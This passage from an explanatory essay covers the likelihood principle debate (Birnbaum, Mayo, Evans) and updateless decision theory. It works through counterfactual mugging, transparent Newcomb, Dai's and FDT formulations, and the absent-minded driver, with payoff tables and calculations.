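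The same steps work for any two outcomes with proportional likelihoods.

### Mayo's and Evans's challenges

Mayo (2014), in *On the Birnbaum Argument for the Strong Likelihood Principle*, objects that Birnbaum's proof uses two incompatible ways of calculating. In the combined experiment, a frequentist who ignores which plan was in use averages the two p-values and gets 0.053 for both outcomes, which is how sufficiency makes them equal. But conditionality, as Mayo understands it, forbids averaging once the plan is known, so the p-value must be 0.073 for one plan and 0.033 for the other. Someone can therefore accept both principles and still report different p-values.

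In a *Discussion* of Mayo's paper (2014), A. P. Dawid replied that she had attacked a straw man, because Birnbaum's conditionality principle states that two pieces of evidence are equivalent and does not prohibit any calculation. Peña and Berger (2017), in *A note on recent criticisms to Birnbaum's theorem*, add that her sufficiency principle also differs from his. These replies successfully defend the theorem as Birnbaum stated it. But Cox's example supports only Mayo's version of conditionality, since it shows only that one should stop averaging over the instruments once one knows which was used. Mayo reports that Birnbaum later blamed his "unqualified equivalence formulation" for leading him to "the monster of the likelihood axiom".

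The other main challenge concerns the last step, where the equalities are joined. Evans (2013), in *What does the proof of Birnbaum's theorem prove?*, points out that being linked by conditionality is not transitive. A can be linked to B, and B to C, when A and C have no direct link. He describes an experiment with two possible states and two different ancillary statistics. The observed data favour state 1, and conditioning on either statistic leaves that estimate unchanged but changes its accuracy. Conditional on one statistic, the method of estimation is right with probability 1/2 in state 1 and 3/4 in state 2. Conditional on the other, the probabilities are 1/3 and 5/6.

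Conditionality links each of these conditional experiments to the original one. Treating them as equivalent to each other requires the further assumption that it does not matter which ancillary statistic one conditions on. Evans thinks most frequentists would reject this assumption. He argues that Birnbaum's theorem needs an assumption of this kind and that adding it makes sufficiency redundant. The example also shows a gap in Cox's remedy, which is to condition on an ancillary statistic but does not specify which ancillary statistic to use. A Bayesian does not have to choose, since the observed data favour state 1 by two to one in all three experiments.

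In *Birnbaum's principles in Venn diagrams*, Lincovil Curivil and Patriota (2026) used Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to verify a version of Birnbaum's theorem for experiments with finitely many states and outcomes. Any method that gives equal outputs whenever conditionality links two outcomes must also give equal outputs whenever the likelihoods are proportional, because a chain of four links can join any such pair. If evidence is a single function and conditionality is an equation, combining the equalities along the chain requires no extra assumption. This helps to locate the disagreement, because they leave open whether conditionality should be an equation.

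Bayesians do not need Birnbaum's theorem to derive the likelihood principle. Evans notes in his comment on Mayo's paper that a form of it follows from conditional probability for anyone with a proper prior. But the prior must not change with the experiment. Some "objective" Bayesians choose priors partly based on the experiment's possible outcomes, and Mayo cites their admission that they must accept some violations of the principle.

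### Error rates as certificates

Frequentists also resist the likelihood principle because error rates show how far a procedure can be trusted. Neyman (1956) argued in *Note on an Article by Sir Ronald Fisher* that a purely probabilistic theory of tests requires studying the probabilities of both rejecting a true hypothesis and accepting a false one. Birnbaum came to reject the likelihood principle because it did not let people assess and control the probability of misleading interpretations.

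Mayo's main example is an experimenter who takes measurements until their average is 1.96 standard errors from zero. With a fixed sample size, a result this far from zero has a p-value of 0.05. But this experimenter is certain to get such a result eventually, even if the true mean is zero. Suppose it takes 169 measurements. The likelihood is proportional to that of the same average from a planned sample of 169, so the likelihood principle treats the two results as equal evidence. In Mayo's view, treating them as equal ignores that the experimenter's procedure was bound to produce an apparent effect.

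The conclusion a Bayesian should draw from the 169 measurements depends on the prior. With a flat prior, the central 95% posterior interval will just exclude zero, so an experimenter using this prior and stopping rule will always exclude zero, even when it is the true value. Suppose instead that the prior gives probability 1/2 to a mean of exactly zero and spreads the rest normally around zero, with the standard deviation of a single measurement. The measurements then raise the probability of zero from 1/2 to about 0.66, because a real effect of the size typical under this prior would usually put their average much further from zero.

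More generally, if the true value is drawn from the prior, and the prior is a proper probability distribution, then 95% posterior intervals contain the true value 95% of the time under any stopping rule that is sure to end. This guarantee is an average over states, so coverage can be lower in a particular state or when the prior is wrong. A regulator who must approve a testing procedure for use by many firms may reasonably want protection in each state. The frequentist reply is strongest here, because the regulator has to choose a procedure before seeing any data. It is a much weaker justification for telling someone whose reading came from the imprecise instrument that their interval has 95% confidence. Mayo agrees that this would be misleading, and so accepts conditioning on the instrument while still counting the stopping rule as relevant.

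### Fixed error rates and Bayes risk

The objection applies most clearly to policies that must meet a fixed average error rate. Such a policy can allow more errors on one observation if it allows fewer on another, so an instrument that wasn't used can change the act as well as the reported confidence. For example, suppose a coin toss selects one of two instruments, and the one selected has a standard deviation of 10. The shortest intervals with 95% average coverage extend 16.8 either side of the reading if the other instrument has a standard deviation of 1, 19.6 if it also has a standard deviation of 10, and 27.2 if it has a standard deviation of 100.

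This cannot happen with Bayes risk when the loss is fixed in advance. If the loss penalizes length at 0.0098 per unit, the best half-width for this reading is 16.8 whatever the other instrument is like. When the error rate is fixed instead, the implied penalty per unit of length depends on the unused instrument. It is a tenth as large when that instrument has a standard deviation of 100 as when it has a standard deviation of 1.

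The objection also applies to minimax, though less directly. Suppose someone plans a fixed number of coin tosses to estimate the probability of heads, with squared error as the loss. The minimax estimate is the same as that of a Bayesian whose prior is centred on 1/2 and is more concentrated when more tosses are planned. The experiment's design therefore affects how the data are weighed, as if planning more tosses were evidence that the coin is nearly fair.

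A method that obeys the likelihood principle avoids the objection but can still perform badly when the prior is hard to trust, as in the Robins–Ritov problem (see "Deciding without a trusted prior"). But the objection is no reason to avoid scoring policies by Bayes risk, provided that the policy does not affect which data are likely to appear.

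## Inputs that depend on the policy: updateless decision theory

Someone who can forecast an agent's policy can use the forecast to decide what the agent sees, or how much the agent gains from it. AlephNeil (2010), in *What is Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory?*, draws such problems as game trees with an unusual kind of branching point. Besides the points where the player chooses and the points where chance decides, there are points where a mechanical "telepathic robot" acts on what the player would do in some situation, whether or not that situation ever comes up. The robot is a predictor, and with a predictor in the problem the Bayes risk of a policy becomes

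$$r(\pi, \delta) = \sum_\theta \pi(\theta) \sum_x P(x \mid \theta, \delta)\, L(\theta, \delta(x), \delta)$$

The order of addition still doesn't matter, but the whole policy $\delta$ now appears in every term. Changing the act at one observation can therefore change the probabilities and losses at all the others, so picking the best act separately for each observation no longer guarantees the lowest total.

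*UDT1.01*, a 2024 post on the Alignment Forum, gives an example called XOR blackmail. A house has a 1% chance of termites, which would cost the owner $10,000. A reliable predictor sends the owner a letter if exactly one of two things is true: the house has termites, or the owner would respond to the letter by sending the predictor $100. The letter explains all this.

| Policy on receiving the letter | When the letter arrives | Expected loss beforehand |
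|---|---|---|
| Pay | There are no termites (99%) | 0.99 × $100 + 0.01 × $10,000 = $199 |
| Refuse | There are termites (1%) | 0.01 × $10,000 = $100 |

Refusing is the better policy, since paying does nothing about termites and makes the letter 99 times as likely to arrive. But an owner who follows EDT will pay once the letter arrives, because paying is then a sign that there are no termites and refusing is a sign that there are. The owner therefore compares a loss of $100 with a loss of $10,000. An owner who follows CDT refuses, because paying cannot remove termites, so scoring whole policies corrects only EDT in this case.

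### Counterfactual mugging

In *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009), Vladimir Nesov describes a case where CDT and EDT both recommend departing from the best policy. An honest and reliable predictor, traditionally called Omega, tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, Omega gives the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid after tails. The coin has landed tails, and Omega explains the arrangement and asks for the money.

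| Policy when asked | Result after heads | Result after tails | Average before the toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | +$10,000 | −$100 | +$4,950 |
| Refuse | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Paying is better by $4,950 when evaluated before the toss, but after tails it loses $100 and gains nothing. The probabilities of heads and tails don't depend on the policy, but the result after heads depends on whether the agent would pay after tails, so the two columns of results can't be optimised separately.

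Nesov removed the usual reasons for paying. The agent will never meet Omega again, so it has no reputation to protect. It first hears of the deal after the toss, so it could not have signed a contract beforehand. He adds that the coin lands tails in nearly all branches of a many-worlds universe, to address readers who might pay for the sake of a copy of themselves in another branch.

The predictor does not have to be very accurate. If Omega predicts correctly with probability $p$, paying is worth $5{,}000p - 50$ beforehand and refusing is worth $5{,}000(1-p)$, so paying is the better policy whenever $p$ is above 0.505.

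In the discussion under Nesov's post, one reader argued that anyone who wants to be the sort of person who pays must pay when the time comes. Another replied that the coin has already landed, so an even chance of winning is no longer on offer. This is the disagreement that the agreement theorem left open. The principle of resolve supports paying, since paying was part of the best plan. Counting only the cases that the evidence leaves open supports refusing. (Some defenders of paying, as in *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment*, treat it as cooperation with one's past self, which suggests that the two sides may be answering different questions.)

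The timing of a commitment also matters. The entry on updateless decision theory at the discussion site LessWrong describes a case in which Omega scans the agent and later consults the scan. An agent who follows CDT would commit to paying before the scan, because the scan would copy the commitment. After the scan, the same agent would decline to commit, even before learning how the coin landed, because nothing they do now can change the scan. An agent who follows EDT would commit at any time before learning the result, as long as they regard their own choice as good evidence of what the scan will show. CDT's refusal in this case therefore comes partly from its view of what the agent's choice can affect, and not only from conditioning on the coin.

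Another reader of Nesov's post raised the possibility of a second being, No-mega, who asks for nothing and gives $10,000 to anyone who would *refuse* Omega. Suppose the agent will meet No-mega with probability $q$ and Omega otherwise. A policy of paying Omega is then worth $4{,}950(1-q)$ and a policy of refusing is worth $10{,}000q$, so refusing is better if $q$ is above about 0.33. Defenders of paying replied that the problem stipulates Omega and gives no reason to expect No-mega. That reply is fair, but it relies on the agent's information about which being has appeared. An agent who never conditions on anything needs a prior that already favours Omega. Choosing that prior is a separate problem (see "Which prior an updateless agent should use").

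### Transparent Newcomb

The best-known decision problem involving a predictor is Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969. In the version in *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017), a transparent box holds $1,000 and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take both boxes or only the opaque one. A predictor who is right 99% of the time has already put the million in the opaque box if she predicted that the agent would take only that box. CDT recommends taking both boxes, since the choice cannot change what is in them. EDT recommends taking only the opaque box, since doing so is strong evidence that the million is there.

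The agent in this problem learns nothing relevant before choosing, so a policy is just an act. The disagreement between CDT and EDT about it therefore has nothing to do with conditioning on data. Making both boxes transparent adds an observation. In the version in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023), the predictor puts in the million if and only if she predicts that the agent would take one box if it saw the million there.

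An agent who sees the million can take both boxes for $1,001,000 or only the second for $1,000,000. CDT and EDT recommend taking both, because the agent already knows what the second box contains and its choice provides no further evidence about it. An agent who would take both boxes on seeing the million will normally find the second box empty.

With two possible observations and two acts, there are four deterministic policies. *Thoughts on the transparent Newcomb's problem*, an Effective Altruism Forum post, names them and works out what the box would contain under each, depending on which observation the predictor simulates. The results below assume a perfect predictor.

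| Policy | On seeing the million | On seeing an empty box | Predictor simulates the full box | Predictor simulates the empty box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-boxer | Takes one | Takes one | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Two-boxer | Takes both | Takes both | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Conformist | Takes one | Takes both | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| Rebel | Takes both | Takes one | $0 | $1,001,000 |

Under MacDermott and colleagues' rule, the predictor simulates what the agent would do on seeing a full box. The one-boxer and the conformist then tie, because they differ only in front of an empty box, which neither will see. If the predictor is right only 99% of the time, the conformist does better, expecting $990,010 to the one-boxer's $990,000. One time in 100 the predictor wrongly leaves the box empty, and the conformist still collects the $1,000. So the best policy under this rule is to take one box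 if it is full and both if it is empty.

If the predictor simulates the empty box instead, the rebel does best. The rebel takes both boxes when the million is there, as CDT and EDT recommend, and leaves the $1,000 behind when the box is empty. With a 99% accurate predictor, one rebel in 100 will face an empty box and leave with nothing, but the rebel's expected gain of $990,990 is still the highest of the four policies. The common claim that policy-level evaluation recommends one-boxing in transparent Newcomb therefore depends on what the predictor simulates.

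Having the predictor forecast what the agent will actually do does not avoid the choice, because her forecast about the rebel is wrong either way. The rebel takes both boxes if she puts in the million and one box if she does not.

### Dai's algorithm

The updateless approach takes its name from a proposal in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009) by Wei Dai. Dai asks the reader to imagine being the decision algorithm of an AI, called $S$. The algorithm receives an input $x$, which contains all the AI's memories and sensory data, and must return an output $a$. Dai models the world as a computer program that calls $S$ at various points. Since the agent may not know which program the world is, there can be a list of candidates, with a prior over them and a utility for each way that each program might run. On receiving $x$, the algorithm does the following:

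1. For each possible output $a$, estimate how every program on the list would run if $S$ returned $a$ on input $x$.
2. Calculate the expected utility of those runs, using the prior weights.
3. Return the output with the highest expected utility.

The estimates in step 1 come from what Dai calls a "mathematical intuition subroutine", whose workings he leaves as an open problem. Besides direct calls to $S$, the estimates have to cover other subroutines that always give the same output as $S$ and predictors' models of $S$, because these also vary with what $S$ returns.

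The algorithm uses the input $x$ to determine which output is under consideration, but it never computes a posterior, so the weights on the programs stay the same. If a program never calls $S$ with $x$ and does not otherwise depend on the answer, it adds the same amount to the expected utility of every output, so leaving it out does not change which output is best. In ordinary problems, leaving out such programs has the same effect as conditioning on $x$.

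In counterfactual mugging, conditioning on the coin flip discards a case whose payoff still depends on the agent's answer. Dai writes the problem as a short program in which the agent starts with $100. On the losing side (heads in his version), Omega asks for money, and the program calls $S$ and subtracts $100 if $S$ pays. On the winning side, the program uses Omega's prediction of what $S$ would return on the losing side, and adds $10,000 if the prediction is that $S$ pays. If the prediction is reliable, paying leaves the agent with $0 on the losing side and $10,100 on the winning side, an average of $5,050. Refusing leaves $100 on both, so paying is better by $4,950 on average, as before.

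### The urn

Dai's other example shows that an agent who never updates can still learn from experience. An urn contains five red balls and five white ones, and someone draws them out one at a time. Before each draw, the agent states a probability that the next ball will be red. The agent's score for each draw is the base-2 logarithm of the probability they gave to the colour that came up. Scores are zero or negative, and higher is better.

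A policy for this game assigns a prediction to each possible history of colours. There are 671 such histories, counting the empty one before the first draw. The best policy is the one with the highest average score over all 10! orders in which the balls could come out. The probability it gives to red is the fraction of the remaining balls that are red. A Bayesian who conditions on the draws so far would give the same probabilities.

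Dai gives a sample run in which the first seven balls are red, red, white, white, red, red and red. The predictions begin at 0.5, 0.444 and 0.375. After the seventh ball only white ones are left, so the last three predictions are 0. The total score is −7.977. This policy gets the same total in every run, because there are 252 equally likely sequences of colours, and the probabilities it gives to the colours that come up always multiply to 1/252. Predicting 0.5 every time would always score −10.

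The agreement theorem explains the result. The draws don't depend on the agent's predictions, and the score for each prediction depends only on that prediction and the ball. The average score therefore splits into one term per history, and the best prediction for each term is the conditional probability. Dai suggests that an agent could also find roughly the right policy by generating random functions from histories to predictions and keeping the one with the best average. Counting the balls is much easier, though, because a random function would have to get 671 numbers right.

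### Choosing an act or choosing a policy

McAllister, in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, wrote out the formulas for Dai's original theory, now called UDT 1.0, and for a revision called UDT 1.1. Let $E$ be one complete account of how every program on the list runs, and $U(E)$ its utility. Let $M$ be the mathematical intuition, which gives the probability of $E$ on the supposition that $S$ behaves in a certain way. An agent who conditions on the data, one who follows UDT 1.0 and one who follows UDT 1.1 maximise these three quantities:

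$$\text{Conditioning:}\quad \sum_E P(E \mid x, a)\, U(E)$$

$$\text{UDT 1.0:}\quad \sum_E M(E \mid S(x) = a)\, U(E)$$

$$\text{UDT 1.1:}\quad \sum_E M(E \mid S = \delta)\, U(E)$$

The conditioning agent treats $x$ as evidence about the world. A UDT 1.0 agent uses $x$ only when it supposes that $S$ would return $a$ if it received $x$. A UDT 1.1 agent finds the best policy $\delta^*$ without using $x$, then takes the action $\delta^*(x)$.

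Dai introduced the revision in 2010 because UDT 1.0 can fail when an agent must coordinate its acts across different inputs. Suppose Omega copies an agent and tells one copy that it is number 1 and the other that it is number 2. Each must choose A or B without communicating. Each gets $10 if their choices differ and nothing if they match.

Copy 1, following UDT 1.0, asks what would happen if $S(1)$ were A. If $S(2)$ would then also be A, then by symmetry $S(1)$ being B would make $S(2)$ B, and both options are worth nothing. If $S(2)$ would instead be B, then by symmetry both options are worth $10, so the copy is indifferent and may as well choose A. But copy 2 runs the same code and reasons the same way, so it also chooses A, and they get nothing.

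UDT 1.1 avoids this by comparing the four policies. The two that give both numbers the same letter earn nothing. The other two, "A for 1, B for 2" and "B for 1, A for 2", each earn $10 per copy. The copies run the same code, so they break the tie in the same way, and each carries out its part of the same policy.

UDT 1.0 could also succeed here if $M$ favoured A for copy 1 and B for copy 2, since the formula puts no limits on $M$. But whoever built such an $M$ would already have had to solve the coordination problem.

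LessWrong's entry has a variant where the copies should agree. Someone tosses a coin, shows the agent the result and offers a choice of $10 or $20. This person also simulates what the agent would have chosen if the coin had landed the other way, and pays nothing if the two choices differ. An agent who follows UDT 1.0 may treat the simulated choice as independent of its own, and will then choose $10 if it thinks the chance that the simulated choice is $20 is less than one in three. An agent who follows UDT 1.1 always chooses $20, because the policy of choosing $20 whichever way the coin lands is worth more than any other.

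*UDT1.01* likens the versions of an agent who receive different inputs to players in a game who all want the same thing. A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of choices where no player can do better by changing only their own choice. In such a game, a Nash equilibrium can be worse for everyone than another set of choices, as it is when both versions choose $10. This could not happen in the disease test, because the doctor's best response to a positive result did not depend on what they would have done after a negative one.

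UDT 1.1 is hard to compute because it has to compare so many policies. With two acts and two possible observations at each of ten steps, there are 1,023 histories at which to act, which gives $2^{1{,}023}$ policies, or about $10^{308}$. If there are no predictors, the agent can avoid the search by working backwards from the last step. No shortcut works in general with predictors because, as *UDT1.01* points out, for any policy, some possible environment rewards exactly that policy and punishes every other one.

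*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) gives a general argument for choosing policies. An agent who chooses policies does at least as well as one who conditions on everything they see, because conditioning is itself a policy they can choose, and the best policy sometimes requires actions that a conditioning agent cannot take. The argument is sound, but it measures performance by expected utility under the prior, so it will not persuade someone who has just seen tails and thinks the prior is out of date.

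### What would happen if the policy were different?

The formulas for UDT require supposing that $S$ returned $a$ or that $S$ were $\delta$, but they do not specify how to work out what would then be true. There are at least three candidate methods.

In the evidential approach, the agent conditions on the proposition that their policy is $\delta$, as if someone had told them so. According to LessWrong's entry, Dai's formulation is closer to this than to causal decision theory (CDT). In the causal approach, the agent imagines an outside intervention that sets the policy and leaves everything before it unchanged. In the logical approach, Yudkowsky and Soares's *functional decision theory* (FDT) treats the agent's decision as the output of a mathematical function, which the agent's brain computes and which a good predictor also computes, or at least models. The agent then asks what would be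 true if that function had a different output.

Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate this with two calculators on opposite sides of the world. If one shows 7,336 as the sum of 6,288 and 1,048, the other will too, though neither affects the other. They say that the two calculators *subjunctively depend* on the same function, and that an agent and a good predictor do too.

MacDermott and colleagues compare the theories as formulas on a causal graph. EDT maximises expected utility given the act and the observation. CDT does the same with an intervention on the act. FDT intervenes on the decision rule and drops the observation:

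$$\text{EDT: } \mathbb{E}[U \mid a, x] \qquad \text{CDT: } \mathbb{E}[U \mid do(a), x] \qquad \text{FDT: } \mathbb{E}[U \mid do(\delta)]$$

FDT therefore departs from CDT in two ways, by choosing a policy without conditioning on $x$ and by using logical dependence instead of physical causation. MacDermott and colleagues find that the first change is enough for an agent to take only one box in transparent Newcomb. The decision rule physically causes the prediction, so an updateless version of CDT would also take only one box on seeing the million.

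In the *twin prisoner's dilemma*, an agent and a psychological twin sit in separate rooms, and each either cooperates or defects. Neither sees anything before choosing, so a policy is again just an act. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, each gets $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. If only physical causation counts, the agent's choice cannot affect the twin's, and defecting pays $1,000 more whatever the twin does. If logical dependence also counts, the agent treats the twin's choice as matching its own, so cooperating is better. Any improvement here comes from a different view of what depends on the agent's decision, not from evaluating policies instead of acts.

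The choice between evidential and logical suppositions matters in the *smoking lesion* problem. In an imaginary world, smoking does not cause cancer, but a lesion makes people love smoking and also gives them cancer 99% of the time. The agent would enjoy smoking. On its simplest reading, EDT recommends abstaining, because smoking is evidence of the lesion. FDT recommends smoking, because a lesion, unlike a predictor, does not model the agent's reasoning.

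AlephNeil concludes that UDT also recommends smoking, because the agent gets to write its own code and the lesion cannot have determined part of it in advance. One reader who otherwise praised the post thought that changing the problem this way "seems like cheating". The objection has merit, because UDT's formula does not give the answer until someone decides which correlations between the agent's code and the rest of the world to keep.

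Soares and Fallenstein describe two attempts to make the logical version precise. The first is to draw a graph like those for causal models, with a node for the agent's algorithm and arrows to everything that depends on it. Drawing the graph requires finding every copy of the algorithm in the world, including any written in another programming language. It also requires an account of algorithms that only resemble the agent's, such as that of an opponent who does what the agent does 80% of the time.

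The second attempt uses proofs. The agent goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst and, for each one, looks for a policy $\delta$ and a proof that the outcome follows *if* the agent's algorithm returns $\delta$. It adopts the first policy for which it finds such a proof. Soares and Fallenstein apply this to a blackmailer who has read the agent's source code and will release a computer virus only if the agent would pay $100 million to stop it. There is a proof that refusing leads to the best outcome, a loss of zero, so the agent refuses.

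This method can fail because, in logic, a false assumption implies anything. Suppose a very simple algorithm always returns "low", which is worth 1, when "medium" would be worth 2 and "high" 3. Since it can be proved that the algorithm does not return "medium", it can also be proved that if it did, the result would be worth 3. Someone using the method to find this algorithm's best option might therefore pick "medium". Soares and Fallenstein report that the problem disappears when the search analyses itself, because it then cannot prove that it will reject any particular policy. This leaves open what a false supposition about an algorithm should imply in general.

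Conditioning on the policy instead of searching for proofs has a similar difficulty. If the agent is deterministic, every policy but one has probability zero, so probabilities conditional on those policies are undefined. Schwarz made the related criticism in 2018 that FDT requires agents to suppose something impossible and still needs a rule for computing the probabilities of outcomes under that supposition.

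These are serious gaps in UDT as a general theory. They matter less in counterfactual mugging and transparent Newcomb, where the problem statement specifies what the predictor will do for each policy. In these problems, the evidential, causal and logical versions all give the same table, as long as the causal version sets the policy before the predictor reads it.

### Who gets the gain

Abram Demski distinguishes two kinds of cases where choosing updatelessly has a higher expected value. In *all-upside* cases, the agent who makes the choice gets the benefit. In *mixed-upside* cases, the benefit goes to versions of the agent that saw something else and that the choosing agent now believes do not exist.

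His all-upside example is a form of Newcomb's problem called Agent Simulates Predictor. The agent has enough computing power to work out exactly what the predictor predicted. The predictor has less, but can still reason about the agent in general terms. If the agent works out the prediction and then responds to it, taking both boxes will look better whatever the prediction was. The predictor can foresee this, so it will leave the opaque box empty. An agent who takes one box whatever the calculation shows will find the million in it. The calculation has only one correct result, so no version of the agent has to lose money for another version to win the million.

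Soares and Fallenstein describe a game, due to Vladimir Slepnev, in which extra predictive power does similar harm. A human and an agent each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets the number of dollars they wrote. Otherwise both get nothing. The agent can simulate the human perfectly, and the human knows only that the agent is a powerful predictor. The human writes 9, and the agent, having predicted this, writes 1. An agent known to write 5 regardless of its prediction could expect to get $5, because a sensible human would also write 5. But Soares and Fallenstein's proof-based version of UDT also writes 1, so calling a theory updateless does not guarantee that it will do well, even in all-upside cases.

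In counterfactual mugging, an agent that sees tails is asked to pay $100, and an agent that sees heads receives $10,000 if it would have paid on tails. Whether paying is worthwhile depends on how much weight the agent gives to heads after seeing tails. UDT uses the prior probability of heads, one half, so it pays. If the prior probability of tails were above 100/101, the best policy would be to refuse.

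Transparent Newcomb is harder to classify. If a perfect predictor simulates the agent seeing a full box, everyone whose policy is to take one box on seeing the million gets it, so no version of the agent loses money so that another can gain. But for an agent who already sees the million, taking one box still gives up $1,000 according to their posterior. Unlike the agent who saw tails, this agent would not be seeing what they see if they had a different policy.

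In a symmetric version of the mugging, Omega asks for $100 however the coin lands, then pays $10,000 if the agent would have paid on the other side. Whichever way the coin lands, an agent who pays on both sides ends up with $9,900, and one who refuses on both sides gets nothing. This is a stronger case for choosing policies, because paying on both sides beats refusing on both sides for any prior over the coin. Someone could accept it and still refuse in Nesov's version, because there the paying policy leaves an agent who saw tails $100 worse off.

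Demski thinks a decision theory can be designed to get the gains in all-upside cases without accepting the losses in mixed-upside ones. Choosing the policy with the highest prior expected utility naturally gets the gains and accepts the losses. He suggests using separate mechanisms for the two kinds of case, since an all-upside gain can be shown without relying on a particular prior. This gives someone who doubts that they should pay Omega a reason not to reject policy-level evaluation altogether.

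### Is UDT frequentist?

The 2012 comment that called UDT "a very frequentist thing to do" is right that UDT evaluates a procedure over inputs the agent did not receive. But a UDT agent also averages over states with a prior, so it maximises the negative of Bayes risk.

The reasons for considering other inputs also differ. Frequentists count them even when nobody predicts the statistician's policy, whereas in UDT they matter only if the agent's answer affects what happens in those cases. Nobody predicts the policy in Cox's example of the two instruments, so with the loss function used earlier, an updateless statistician would choose the same intervals as a Bayesian. Given the same prior and no predictor, they would also make the same bet after 9 heads and 3 tails whether the plan was to stop at 12 tosses or at the third tail. UDT therefore gives the Bayesian answer to the questions that divide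 Bayesians from frequentists in ordinary statistics.

The comparison fits some later work better. *UDT1.01* recommends borrowing from learning theory, where the aim is an algorithm that learns to do well in *every* environment in some set, rather than on average under a prior. This aim is close to the frequentist demand for a guarantee in each state. *UDT1.01* argues that research on UDT stalled partly because people tried to handle every environment that could read a policy. No algorithm can learn to do well in all of those, so the set has to be smaller.

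*UDT1.01* also connects worst-case reasoning with predictors. Someone who prepares for the worst case chooses as they would against an opponent who sees their policy and then picks the state in which it does worst. In the disease test, a doctor with no prior who treats a random 4/9 of the patients with negative results is guarding against such an opponent. But whether a patient has the disease doesn't depend on the doctor's treatment policy, so the doctor needs another reason for this caution, such as having no prior worth trusting.

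## Forgetting and copies: when one observation occurs more than once

The agreement theorem assumes that the chooser meets each observation once and remembers it. But a forgetful chooser may meet the same observation twice without knowing it, and a predictor may show a simulation of an agent exactly what the agent will later see. The act for that observation then matters in two situations, and the chooser needs some view about which one they are in.

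### The absent-minded driver

The standard example comes from Piccione and Rubinstein's *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (1997). A man in a bar is planning his drive home. The second highway exit leads home, with a payoff of 4. The first leads to a disastrous area, with a payoff of 0. If he passes both exits, he will spend the night at a motel, with a payoff of 1. The two intersections look the same, and at the second he will not remember passing the first. He has no way to leave himself a note.

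His policy is a single probability $p$ of continuing whenever he reaches an intersection. He gets home if he continues once and then exits, and he ends up at the motel if he continues twice, so the policy is worth

$$V(p) = 4p(1-p) + p^2 = 4p - 3p^2$$

Always exiting is worth 0, always continuing is worth 1, and tossing a coin at each intersection is worth 1.25. The best policy is to continue with probability 2/3, which is worth 4/3. Randomising helps because the driver may then act differently at the two intersections. Piccione and Rubinstein show that randomising can beat every deterministic policy only if the chooser may make the same observation twice in one run of events.

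Now suppose the driver is at an intersection. Under this plan he reaches the first intersection on every trip and the second on two trips out of three, so he believes with probability 3/5 that this is the first. He reconsiders, and looks for the best single probability to use from here on. If this is the first intersection, that probability is worth $V(p)$. If it is the second, it is worth $4(1-p) + p$, or $4 - 3p$. He therefore maximises

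$$\tfrac{3}{5}(4p - 3p^2) + \tfrac{2}{5}(4 - 3p)$$

and chooses $p = 1/3$. This seems to be worth 1.8, against 1.6 for the original plan. Yet before the trip, continuing with probability 1/3 was worth only 1. Piccione and Rubinstein find this paradoxical because the driver always knew he would reach an intersection, and what he wants has not changed.

The new calculation counts some results twice, because $V(p)$ already includes what happens at the second intersection and the other term adds it again. This gives too much weight to trips that reach the second intersection, where exiting is better than continuing. The driver's belief also goes out of date when he changes the plan. If he continues only one time in three, he should believe with probability 3/4 that he is at the first intersection, and he would then prefer to continue half the time. If he keeps revising, he will settle on continuing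 with probability 4/9, for an expected payoff of about 1.19.

### Holding the other act fixed

Aumann, Hart and Perry replied in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, in the same issue of *Games and Economic Behavior*, that the driver's considerations when planning and when acting differ but do not conflict. In their view, a driver at an intersection controls only what he does there, so he should treat his behaviour at the other intersection as fixed. If he continues with probability 2/3 at the other one, his options are as follows.

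| Act now | Value at the first intersection (probability 3/5) | Value at the second (probability 2/5) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | 2 | 1 | 1.6 |
| Exit | 0 | 4 | 1.6 |

The driver is indifferent, so he has no reason to abandon the plan. This is not a coincidence. A driver who usually continues with probability $p$ will believe with probability $1/(1+p)$ that he is at the first intersection. The advantage of continuing over exiting is then

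$$\frac{1}{1+p}(4 - 3p) - \frac{p}{1+p}\cdot 3 = \frac{4 - 6p}{1+p}$$

The numerator is the slope of $V$, so the driver is indifferent exactly where that slope is zero, at 2/3.

The reply shows that the best plan survives reconsideration, but not that the driver will carry it out. An indifferent driver has no reason not to exit for certain, and if he reasons the same way at both intersections, he will exit at the first and get 0. The result also depends on how the driver's ignorance works. In *The Not-So-Absent-Minded Driver*, Board constructs a case where the situations the player cannot tell apart no longer fall into separate groups, and the best plan does not survive reconsideration.

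### Optimal plans and stable plans

A plan is *stable* if someone following it never expects to gain by departing from it. Aumann and colleagues show that the best plan is stable, but bad plans can be stable too. Suppose the first exit is worth 1, the second 0 and the motel 2. The best plan is to always continue, which is worth 2. Always exiting is worth only 1, but it is also stable. A driver who always exits knows that he is at the first intersection, and he expects that if he continued just this once, he would exit at the second intersection and get 0.

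Stability depends on what the agent thinks it is changing. An agent that follows CDT assumes that acting differently here leaves its other acts unchanged. One that follows EDT treats acting differently here as evidence that it does the same wherever it makes the same observation. Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023), in *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games*, give an example that distinguishes the two. An agent chooses left, centre or right. Going left returns it to the same choice with no memory of the first. Later it chooses X or Y. It gets 5 for going left, then right, then choosing X, and 1 for going right immediately and choosing Y. All other outcomes are worth 0.

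| Plan | Value | Stable under CDT | Stable under EDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre, then X | 0 | Yes | No |
| Right, then Y | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| Left or right with equal probability, then X | 1.25 | Yes | Yes |

An agent who always goes to the centre gains nothing by going left or right at only one visit, because getting the 5 requires going both left and right. It can get 1.25 by changing its behaviour at both visits. An agent following the second plan would have to change its earlier and later choices together, but those choices follow different observations, so even EDT holds one fixed while evaluating the other.

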